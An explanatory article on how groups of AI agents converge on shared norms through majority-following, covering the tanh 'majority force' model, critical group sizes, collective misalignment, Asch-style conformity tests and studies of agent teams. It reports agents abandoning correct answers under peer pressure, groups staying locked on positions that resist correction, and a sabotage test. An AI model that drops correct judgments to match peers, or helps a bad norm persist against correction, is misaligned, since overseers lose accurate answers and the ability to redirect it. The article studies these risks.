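# Coordinated groups of AI agents: how they settle on bad norms and why they can be hard to redirect

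## What is an AI agent collective, and how can it agree without a leader?

An AI agent collective is a set of AI agents whose choices depend on what other agents in the set say or do. It doesn't need a leader or a common goal. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that acts over several steps with little human direction, usually using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers already build agents to write software and help with research, and ScienceAlert reported in August 2026 that they have also tried some out together aboard a satellite. Ten copies of a model that serve ten customers separately aren't a collective, but they become one once each copy reads the others' answers before writing its own.

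Collectives can arrive at conventions and norms. A convention is a shared choice among equally good options, such as indenting code with tabs or with spaces, and agents keep it because others do. A norm is a shared practice that agents treat as what the group does or accepts, which can be running the tests before handing in code or skipping them. In practice the two overlap. ScienceAlert gives the example of a shared codebase in which agents keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already the common one. The choice spreads as a convention does, even though the options are not equally good.

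### How one agent's choice reaches another

In the simplest arrangement, every agent sees what all the others have chosen. Agents can also meet in pairs, so that each knows only what its own past partners did. Conventions can form this way too, and Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, mention groups of tens of agents that have developed them.

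Agents working on a common project also communicate through a shared record, which may be a file, message board or memory where they see one another's earlier work. *Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems*, a perspective article on large teams of research agents, explains why such teams need one. The number of possible conversations grows with the square of the team's size (50 agents make 1,225 pairs, 1,000 make 499,500), and when a project's history sits in private chats, the agents end up working from different assumptions. A shared record helps with both problems, and it also keeps early choices, good or bad, visible to every later agent.

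An agent's response can depend on how many others it sees, even when the proportions stay the same. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, placed agents built on the small model mistral:7b in a simulated social network and asked them whether they would share a political post. The probability that an agent shared the post was at most 0.01 when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Results from one arrangement therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, and the main experiment below covers only groups in which everyone sees everyone.

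Agents can also agree without influencing one another. Copies of one model share the same training, so a thousand of them, questioned separately, may well give the same answer. The final tally would look the same if they had conformed to one another. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing what the other agents have chosen and checking whether an agent's answer changes with it.

Either a leaning the agents share or the majority they start with can decide what a group agrees on. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 copies of Google's model Gemma 3 27B from a range of starting splits. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups settled on renewable energy from every starting split because the copies shared a leaning towards it. When the choice was between two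 positions on classifying people by gender or by sex, groups of the same model settled on one position from an even split, but on the other in virtually every run where 45 of the 50 agents started with it.

### An experiment with nothing to agree about

Studying influence on its own requires removing every other reason for agents to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia came close to this in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). *Science Advances* published their revised version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, in August 2026. The researchers tested ten models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama), filling each simulated group with copies of a single model.

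In each run, half of the agents start with one option and half with the other. The software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, described as "friends", with a random name such as "X7v" and the current option for each. It then asks the agent which opinion it wants to support. The reply becomes the agent's new option, and the software repeats the process with another agent until everyone agrees or time runs out. The list leaves out the agent's own current choice, and the agent has no memory of earlier turns, so it cannot stick to a position out of consistency. Neither option is correct, and the prompt contains no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow anyone.

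Identical training also gives the agents the same word preferences. Between "yes" and "no", for example, models strongly prefer "yes", whatever the list shows. The researchers therefore named the options k and z, and at each step they swapped the two names with a probability of one half. A preference for the letter k then favours each option equally often, so it cannot produce lasting agreement on either. Swapping did not remove the stronger preference for "yes" over "no", and with those names the agents' responses no longer rose steadily with the size of the majority.

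Each model had 20 runs with groups of 50 agents, and each agent answered about ten times per run. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in every run, and Llama 3 70B did so in some. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did, and their runs ended with at most 37 of the 50 agents on one side.

### The majority force

The researchers then measured how often an agent picks a given option at each possible split of the group. One formula fits the results for nearly all the models:

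P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the collective opinion, which is the number of agents for option A minus the number for option B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 (everyone for B) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (everyone for A). P(m) is the probability that the agent whose turn it is will pick A. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. The majority force, β, sets how steep the curve is. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to pick A or B. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always joining the majority, however slim.

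Suppose 50 agents stand at 30 to 20. Then m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. With β = 2, an agent picks the majority option with probability ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or 0.69. With β = 3.75, the value De Marzo and colleagues gave the idealised magnet that they compared with GPT-4 Turbo, the probability is 0.82. (Strictly, the agent sees 49 others and not 50, which hardly alters the numbers.)

The 0.69 probability of picking the majority option is higher than the 60 per cent share of agents who already hold it, and this small difference makes the majority grow. If all 50 agents answered at that rate, the majority would rise from 30 to between 34 and 35. The next agents would then see a clearer majority and follow it more often, raising it to 41, then 46, then 48. With β = 0.8, the majority shrinks instead. An agent facing the same 30 to 20 split picks the majority option with probability 0.58, which is less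 than 60 per cent, so the majority falls to 29, then 28, until only random variation is left. A group with a strong enough majority force will also move towards one option from an even start, because the random order of the first few replies always puts one option slightly ahead and the group then enlarges that lead.

The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and is influenced by the average direction of all the others. In that model β is the inverse of temperature, and the atoms line up only when the magnet is cool enough. Researchers can use the model's existing mathematics to predict what a whole group of agents will do from one measured number. The shared formula is not evidence about what goes on inside a language model.

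In the preprint, the curve fits nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed no measurable majority force and leaned somewhat toward the minority when the majority was slight. A press release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, nevertheless says that all ten models tended to follow the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues later found the same curve in nine other models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 model, after adding a term h for the model's own bias toward one option.

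Among the original ten models, β at a group size of 50 rose with the model's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and language understanding (a correlation of 0.76). Its correlation with how much text the model can take in at once was weaker (0.49) and not statistically significant. Ten models from three companies are weak evidence for a general law about capability, but a positive relationship is plausible, and later work on newer models is consistent with it.

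### Three regimes, and the size at which unanimity fails

A group stops drifting when the agents' average reply matches the split they see, that is, when m = tanh(βm). What happens next depends on β and the number of agents, N.

Below β = 1, the only solution is m = 0. Majorities appear by chance and dissolve. The group could still become unanimous by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with its size.

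When β is between 1 and roughly ½ ln N (half the natural logarithm of the group's size), a lasting majority forms but does not include everyone. For 1,000 agents, the upper limit is about 3.45. With β = 2, a group of that size would settle near a split of 978 to 22 and stay close to it. The members of the minority would keep changing, because agents without memory keep switching sides. All 1,000 would agree at the same moment only through a rare fluctuation, and the expected wait for one again grows exponentially with N.

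When β is above ½ ln N, ordinary fluctuations are enough to bring in the last dissenters, and the time to unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N. This threshold follows from a quick estimate. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). Multiplying by N gives the expected number of dissenters at any moment, which drops below one once β exceeds ½ ln N.

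For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the β required for unanimity rises. The critical group size is the size at which the two meet. In the first version of the preprint, De Marzo and colleagues placed the limit where β falls to 1, and noted that this was an upper bound. They later adopted the stricter threshold of ½ ln N. The published limits, as ScienceAlert reported them, are smaller than in the first version for the two models with a clear limit, at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo's limit is around 1,000, possibly higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested, so its limit is unknown.

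The formula implies that a group too large for unanimity still has a lasting majority, often an overwhelming one, as long as β stays above 1. The press release instead describes a group beyond the critical size as splitting into two factions, each sticking to its decision. The difference matters for anyone worried about bad norms, since a practice that 978 of 1,000 agents follow is a norm by any reasonable standard. An overseer can use the critical size to judge when the last dissenters stop disappearing, but a larger group may still be united enough to keep a bad norm.

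The sizes are also uncertain. Simulations with commercial models cost money, and the preprint's time to consensus for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), an independent single-author preprint, elicited decisions from six models with the original prompt, looked for the size at which β falls to 1, and found quite different numbers.

| Model | First preprint of De Marzo and colleagues (limit at β = 1) | Published version, as reported by ScienceAlert | Itkin (limit at β = 1) |
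|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 50 | about 30 | about 1,600 (for Llama 3.3 70B) |
| GPT-4o | about 150 | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above 1,000 | about 1,000 or more | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not reached at 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | not tested | none |

Itkin does not claim to match the original values, because his method overestimates β in small groups and his Llama is a later version. He does stand by the division between models whose β eventually falls below 1 and models whose β never does. Even a model with "no limit" may not reach unanimity in large groups. DeepSeek's β stays flat at about 1.9, which is enough for a lasting majority in a group of any size. By the stricter criterion, however, it would stop producing unanimity at around 45 agents, and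 a very large group of DeepSeek agents would settle with about 97 per cent on one side.

Itkin and De Marzo and colleagues also disagree about why β falls in larger groups. Itkin thinks the models lose count. In his tests, agents recognised a strong majority at every group size and struggled only with slim majorities in long lists. When he added the exact tally to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline with group size disappeared. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it, because models with hardly any majority force did well when asked which letter was more frequent in a plain list. On nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 76 per cent for GPT-4o.

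In another check, Itkin asked GPT-4o which opinion was more common without asking it to take a side, and the decline with group size again disappeared. He counts this in favour of his explanation. However, it seems to fit the other one at least as well, because it suggests that GPT-4o can read the long list but falters when it has to choose a side. Although the dispute is open, on either account the limit depends partly on how the software displays the group to its members, so a developer who adds a running tally to the screen may remove the limit unintentionally.

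### What the experiment leaves out

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, with the most recent version dated June 2024, so the published sizes don't establish limits for the agents that companies deploy in late 2026. Itkin's results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 suggest that newer models follow the majority more strongly, but they come from one researcher using a scale from a preprint.

The wording of the prompt can also change the curve. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions, some with "people" in place of "friends". GPT-4 Turbo's curve stayed stable. Two of the versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula does not describe well, and one changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve to a lesser degree. A real task with instructions, tools and history could have a larger effect than rephrasing.

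The comparison with human groups, which gave both versions of the paper their titles, is the weakest part. It relies on Dunbar's number, anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The researchers put this number at about 200 in the preprint, 150 to 200 in the press release, and 150 to 250 in Garcia's slides, *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*. ScienceAlert calls the limit debated. A bigger problem is that Dunbar's number measures something different from the experiment. It concerns people who get to know one another over years through talk and shared history, while the agents only read a list of letters beside random names. De Marzo and colleagues also did not test human groups on the same task, so the experiment cannot show that people would do worse.

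The agents also did no teamwork. Garcia's slides define coordination as staying together when the option does not matter. That describes the test fairly, but it is very different from dividing up a job, working out what a colleague knows, or resisting a majority that is wrong. De Marzo made the same point to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, calling majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". He also expects goals or rewards to make it easier for agents to coordinate. That may be right for shared goals, but the experiment did not test it, and competing goals could well have the opposite effect.

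The experiment establishes something narrower, but it is enough to raise a safety problem. Agents that follow a majority do so without checking whether it is right, and in this test there was no right answer to check for. The first claim to examine is that, if the same pull operates where one option is worse, a group of agents can settle on a bad norm, including one that its members would reject if asked alone. The second is that such a group can be harder to redirect than the same number of independent agents, because a corrected agent goes back to a list on which nearly all the others still hold the old position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues report simulations that support both claims, in groups of 50 agents choosing between two short labels. Much of the evidence on whether the claims hold for agents with real work to do is less clear.

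## What is gained when agents coordinate?

De Marzo and colleagues argue that groups benefit from conformity because they often have to choose quickly, even when nobody knows which option is better. They compare this with animals escaping a predator, when staying together can matter more than which direction they take. They also point out that shared decisions and norms regulate behaviour. An agent that knows how the others format their code can write code that fits theirs without asking.

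De Marzo told ScienceAlert that agents might form "collectives larger than any human team" and tackle problems that people cannot organise themselves to solve. ScienceAlert gives the examples of large scientific, engineering and software projects that run without constant human direction. Developers also have more everyday reasons for using teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agents can divide a job and check one another's work.

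A large project needs agents to do the same thing in some situations, which makes choices quick and behavior predictable, and to do different things in others so that they can divide and check the work.

### Searching for software flaws with and without a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team tested coordination on a task that divides easily. The team gave 45 agents the same instruction to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, the team used its standard method, in which agents work in parallel without contact, each on an assigned part of the code.

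Coordinated agents using the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents using the same model found 21. The coordinated agents produced more text in total, 27 million tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 6.5 million, but fewer tokens per vulnerability, about 100,000 compared with 310,000.

Most of this threefold advantage disappears when the comparison is limited to each project's core directories, where the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability. The independent agents were told to search only those directories, and roughly half of the 266 vulnerabilities were elsewhere. The experiment had no group that could search anywhere but lacked a forum, so it cannot separate the effect of the forum from the effect of being free to search anywhere.

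Coordination may still have helped in ways the totals don't reflect. The coordinated agents built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and the independent agents found nine that the larger group missed. This is a good reason to use both methods.

In this task, an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic also gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, where each agent's code had to work with the rest. All the games were bad, whether the agents organised themselves, had prescribed roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. In the groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview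 avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still completed most of its changes, but its games were also bad. Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste for the quality of the games, so the results do not test coordination alone, but they are still a bad sign for large projects without human direction.

### Tasks where teams win and tasks where they lose

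Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked first as a single agent and then in four kinds of small team. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to match the team's budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked in isolation and the system simply joined their outputs. The other three had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The table shows how far each team scored above or below the single agent.

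| Task | Single agent's mean score | Highest change reported for a team | Lowest change reported for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (isolated agents) |
| Web research | 0.32 | +9% (discussion) | −35% (isolated agents) |
| Office tasks | 0.63 | +6% (discussion) | −11% (isolated agents) |
| Command-line tasks | 0.34 | +2% (isolated agents) | −19% (coordinator) |
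| Fixing software bugs | 0.52 | −2% (coordinator and discussion) | −15% (isolated agents) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.57 | −39% (coordinator and discussion) | −70% (isolated agents) |

The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, so a developer can predict almost nothing from the number of agents alone. The result depends on whether the job can be divided into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third assesses operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

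Even in finance, agents that never exchanged a message gained 57 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several agents, and coordination added the rest.

The evidence that checking helps is weaker than one of the study's headline figures suggests. Kim and colleagues estimate from token use in the agents' logs that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. But teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance after the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

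Kim and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from the same data that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The team of agents had one to plan and talk to the customer, one to operate the database and one to advise on company policy. Yang and Shi registered their study plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

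The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower in the main analysis (95 per cent confidence interval, 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database.

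Yang and Shi also report that their planning agent never saw the specifications of the database tools, and that the database agent executed only about a quarter of its orders to change records exactly as written. Some of the 28 points probably reflects this flaw rather than teamwork itself. Even without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens, so the budget was not the only problem.

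Many reported successes of agent teams can be explained by the number of attempts rather than by teamwork. Five agents make five attempts, and a single model also improves if it answers a question five times and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt and could also be compared with a vote over several independent attempts. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both had the same reasoning budget. They expect teams to do better where a single agent makes poor use of its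 material, for instance because the text is long or noisy.

### Pooling judgments and copying them

A vote over independent attempts works for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785. His theorem, the earliest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group.

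Take 101 agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 101. On average about 61 agents will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority fails only when the count falls two standard deviations short. Three such agents would reach 65 per cent and eleven would reach 75.

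If the first agent is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 100 copy it, the group is also right only 60 per cent of the time, because all 101 votes rest on one judgment. The unanimous vote looks more convincing than a 61 to 40 split among independent agents, but it is much weaker evidence.

Partial copying does nearly as much damage. Suppose the agents answer in turn, each giving its own judgment until one option is two votes ahead, after which everyone follows that option. The right option is the first to lead by two votes with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 per cent. On average, one option takes the lead after about four answers, and the remaining agents' judgments are never counted.

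Real agents will not reach 98 per cent even if they never communicate, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes among 101 agents varies as much as it would among about nine independent agents (101/(1 + 100 × 0.1)). Adding more agents can never raise this equivalent number above ten. Pooling can also reduce accuracy. If each independent agent is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

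Experiments with debate, in which agents read one another's answers and then revise their own, are consistent with this. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents answer separately and then debate. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's summary of their results over 14 pairings of models and tests, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time and a vote on the five first answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy after the debate was 71.5 per cent, so debating lost part of the gain from voting.

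Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate for three rounds. They were about as accurate as a vote over independent answers, but they all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, against 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. An overseer who treats unanimity as a sign of confidence would be misled much more often by the debating group.

Separate voting cannot combine facts that different agents hold. Anthropic tested groups of four agents in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual agents favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

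A similar test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that conformity is one obstacle. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind only 4.4 per cent of the time. Replacing the peers' messages with messages about unrelated questions raised this to 63 per cent. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of one small model, but the difference is large.

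Agents can also fail to use knowledge even when they know who has it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one problem, a classic psychology exercise, they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent received the experts' reasoning. The team's error was 79 per cent larger than that agent's when the others did not know who the expert was, and 82 per cent larger when they did. In the transcripts, the other agents proposed compromises instead of deferring to the expert, and teams that compromised more did worse. Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four.

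The paper's best-known figures, losses of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent on tests of knowledge and reasoning, make teams look worse than they were, because they compare the team with an ideal that uses a correct member's answer whenever there is one. Teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests and 10.5 points below it on the fifth, a mathematics test. Compromise also limited the harm one member could do. When the researchers gave a member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result was barely worse.

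### Which benefits need majority-following

None of these studies measured the majority force of its agents, so we don't know how much of the teams' losses conformity caused. But the study designs do show what each benefit requires.

To divide labour, agents must choose different parts of a job. A coordinator can assign the parts, or agents can claim them on a forum. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes another method, developed at Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, gain or lose money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. Following the majority doesn't help agents divide labour, because an agent that joins the majority on one part of a job leaves another part undone.

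Checking requires a reviewer that will reject what the others accept, and conformity makes that less likely. To share facts or warn each other about a bad practice, agents need only a channel and a willingness to use what they receive through it. Even resisting a saboteur doesn't require conformity, since independent voters can outvote one bad member.

The case for majority-following is stronger for quick choices and predictable behaviour, but other methods can produce these too. In the experiment with the letters k and z, groups of 50 agents could take some 500 replies to settle a question that a coordinator could have settled with one reply and an announcement. A line in a project's instructions can also settle whether to use tabs or spaces, and an agent can follow it without looking at what the others do. Majority-following needs neither a coordinator nor a rule, which matters when nobody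 foresaw the question or when the agents belong to different owners.

Even then, copying the majority helps only if the majority is doing something worth copying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents whose only way to coordinate was a shared job queue flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A rule about taking turns would have helped those agents, but copying the majority would have meant sending more requests.

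Reducing conformity would therefore do little harm in a group that has a coordinator or clear written rules, and it might improve the group's decisions on questions where an answer can be wrong. A group with neither would lose its method for settling arbitrary questions, and its developers would have to provide another.

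## How can individually well-behaved agents settle on a bad position?

In the experiment with the letters k and z, the agents had no reason to prefer either option. On most real questions, though, a model leans one way before it sees what others have chosen. Each reply then depends on both the agent's own leaning and the majority it sees. If the two conflict and agents follow the majority often enough, the group can stay on a position it would not have reached if it had started evenly split.

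De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call this collective misalignment. They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as gun control versus gun rights, and six were matters of taste, such as pizza versus pasta. The procedure, run in groups of 50, was much the same as with k and z, but the starting splits ranged from even to heavily one-sided.

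Whether a group gets stuck depends on both the model and the question. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always chose renewable energy over fossil fuels, but when they chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the starting split could decide the outcome. When 35 of the 50 agents started on the side of biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side. Groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification from every starting split.

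### The majority against the bias

One formula describes the replies of almost all the models on almost all the pairs:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is again the probability that an agent picks option A when the collective opinion is m, and β is the majority force. The new term, h, is the bias, measured on the same scale as m. A positive h favours A. With h = 0.3, an agent that sees an evenly split group responds as an unbiased agent would if A led by 0.3. It is equally likely to pick either option only at m = −0.3, when 65 per cent of the group supports B. If B's majority is larger, the agent is more likely to pick B than A, despite its bias.

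### When a bad majority can last

With the bias included, a group stops drifting when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Plotted against m, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. The group can come to rest only where the two meet.

If β is 1 or less, the S-curve is never steeper than the diagonal, so the two cross only once, on the side the bias favours. A bad majority may take a while to dissolve, but it cannot sustain itself.

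If β is above 1 and there is no bias, they cross three times. The outer crossings are stable, so a group that strays a little from one drifts back. The middle crossing is unstable, and a group on either side of it drifts towards the outer crossing on that side. Adding a bias towards A slides the S-curve to the left. As the bias grows, the middle crossing and the stable crossing on B's side move closer together until they meet, and with any more bias both disappear. The group then ends up at the remaining crossing, on A's side, wherever it starts.

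The limit is the bias at which the two crossings meet. There the S-curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope is also 1. The slope of tanh[β(m + h)] is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which at a crossing equals β(1 − m²). Setting this to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β), with a minus sign because the bad majority supports B. Putting that value back into m = tanh[β(m + h)] and solving for h gives the limit. A bad majority can last if β is above 1 and

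|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. For β = 3, the limit is 0.816 − 0.382, or about 0.43. A bias of 0.3 therefore protects the group with β = 2 but not the one with β = 3.

Suppose both groups have that bias towards A, but 49 of the 50 agents in each support B. If all the agents answered at once in each round, support for B in the group with β = 2 would fall to about 47, then 45, then 44. The decline would then speed up, and A would take the lead in the twelfth round. In the group with β = 3, an agent that sees 49 to 1 still picks B with a probability of about 0.98, so on average only one agent dissents at a time. To escape, the group would need about 13 dissenters at once, because B tends to regain support while it has more than about 37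 supporters.

Chance will eventually produce those 13 dissenters, so physicists call such a state metastable rather than stable. But the expected wait grows exponentially with group size, so the difference matters little in practice for large groups.

The example also shows that an ordinary test could mislead. An agent with β = 2 and a bias of 0.3 picks A 77 per cent of the time when shown an evenly split list, while an agent with β = 3 and the same bias picks it 86 per cent of the time. A tester would rate the second agent as more dependable, but only a group of agents like the second can get stuck on B. The bias needed to prevent this rises with β (it is about 0.61 at β = 5) but never reaches 1. A bias of 1 or more would protect a group at any β, because even unanimous opposition would not make an agent more likely to pick B than A.

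### How often models fall inside the limit

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each combination of model and opinion pair and plotted them on a phase diagram, a chart that also shows the limit as a line. The region where a bad majority can last contained more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. For Gemma, the gender pair lies inside this region and the pair of renewable energy and fossil fuels lies outside it, as the simulations had suggested.

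They then tested the limit directly by drawing 20 pairs at random for each of the nine models and running ten simulations of each pair, starting with about 95 per cent of the agents on the side that the bias opposed. Groups inside the region tended to stay on the side where they started, and groups outside it returned to the side they leaned towards. This is good evidence for the mathematics, because the random draw left little room to choose convenient cases. It confirms that a group's behaviour follows from its members' replies under this prompt.

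The percentages are less reliable than the limit. Across five wordings of the prompt, tested on three models, the S-curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be inside the region with one wording and outside it with another. The list of pairs is also not a representative sample. Three of the 100 concern guns, three concern abortion, and two are nearly identical pairs about the right to die. The figure of about 60 per cent describes this list and this prompt, and is not an estimate of the chance that a group of Gemini agents will go wrong.

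### Questions with a right answer

Researchers have adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch to test whether a majority makes agents abandon something they know, which opinions about gun control can't show. In the 1950s, Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after others had given an obviously wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave a similar task to 12 open models, which anyone can download. Each model had to decide which of two lines, colours or boxes of dots matched a reference. The researchers used only images that the model always judged correctly on its own, then added wrong replies from other "participants" to the prompt. As the number of wrong replies rose to ten, some models came close to giving the wrong answer every time. For others, the error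 rate levelled off after three or four wrong replies, as it tends to with people.

Conformity increased when the colours were harder to tell apart. In the most closely examined model, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the replies were correct and almost disappeared when half were. Most models also conformed more when the prompt told them that the other participants would see their answer, as is always the case for agents that work through a shared record.

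Tests of knowledge give a wider range of results. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open models to answer alone, then told them that four other models all agreed on a different, wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (a harder set of science questions), and SimpleQA (which asks for short facts without offering options). In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used three peers that gave wrong answers and asked about facts that take two steps to recall, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six wrong statements between a model's first and second answers.

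All these researchers counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly alone, so the error rate without peers starts at zero.

| Study and task | Wrong peers | Error rate alone | Error rate under the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellina and colleagues, visual comparisons | up to 10 | 0% | close to 100% in some models |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 4 | 0% | 22.8% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 4 | 0% | 54.8% |
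| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 4 | 0% | 71.0% |
| Ni and Zou, two-step facts | 3 | 0% | 8% to 90%, depending on the model |
| Hu and Qu, questions from seven datasets | 6 | 0% at first, 10.3% when asked to double-check | 57.4% (79.4% if the peers were "experts") |

Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that the model had kept when only one peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted it, the model still abandoned 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. On each test, it switched to the peers' answer in more than 80 per cent of these reversals.

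These tests each set one model against a script rather than observing a live group, but they still bear on whether a wrong consensus could last. Hussain and Nielbo ran the models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random variation, so 22.8 per cent means that a typical model gave in on roughly a quarter of the questions and held firm on the rest. If five copies of such a model had all settled on the wrong answer to a question where it gives in, each copy would see four wrong peers and repeat the error. On the other questions, the agents would abandon the false consensus as soon as they reconsidered. The danger is therefore concentrated in particular questions, as it was with the opinion pairs.

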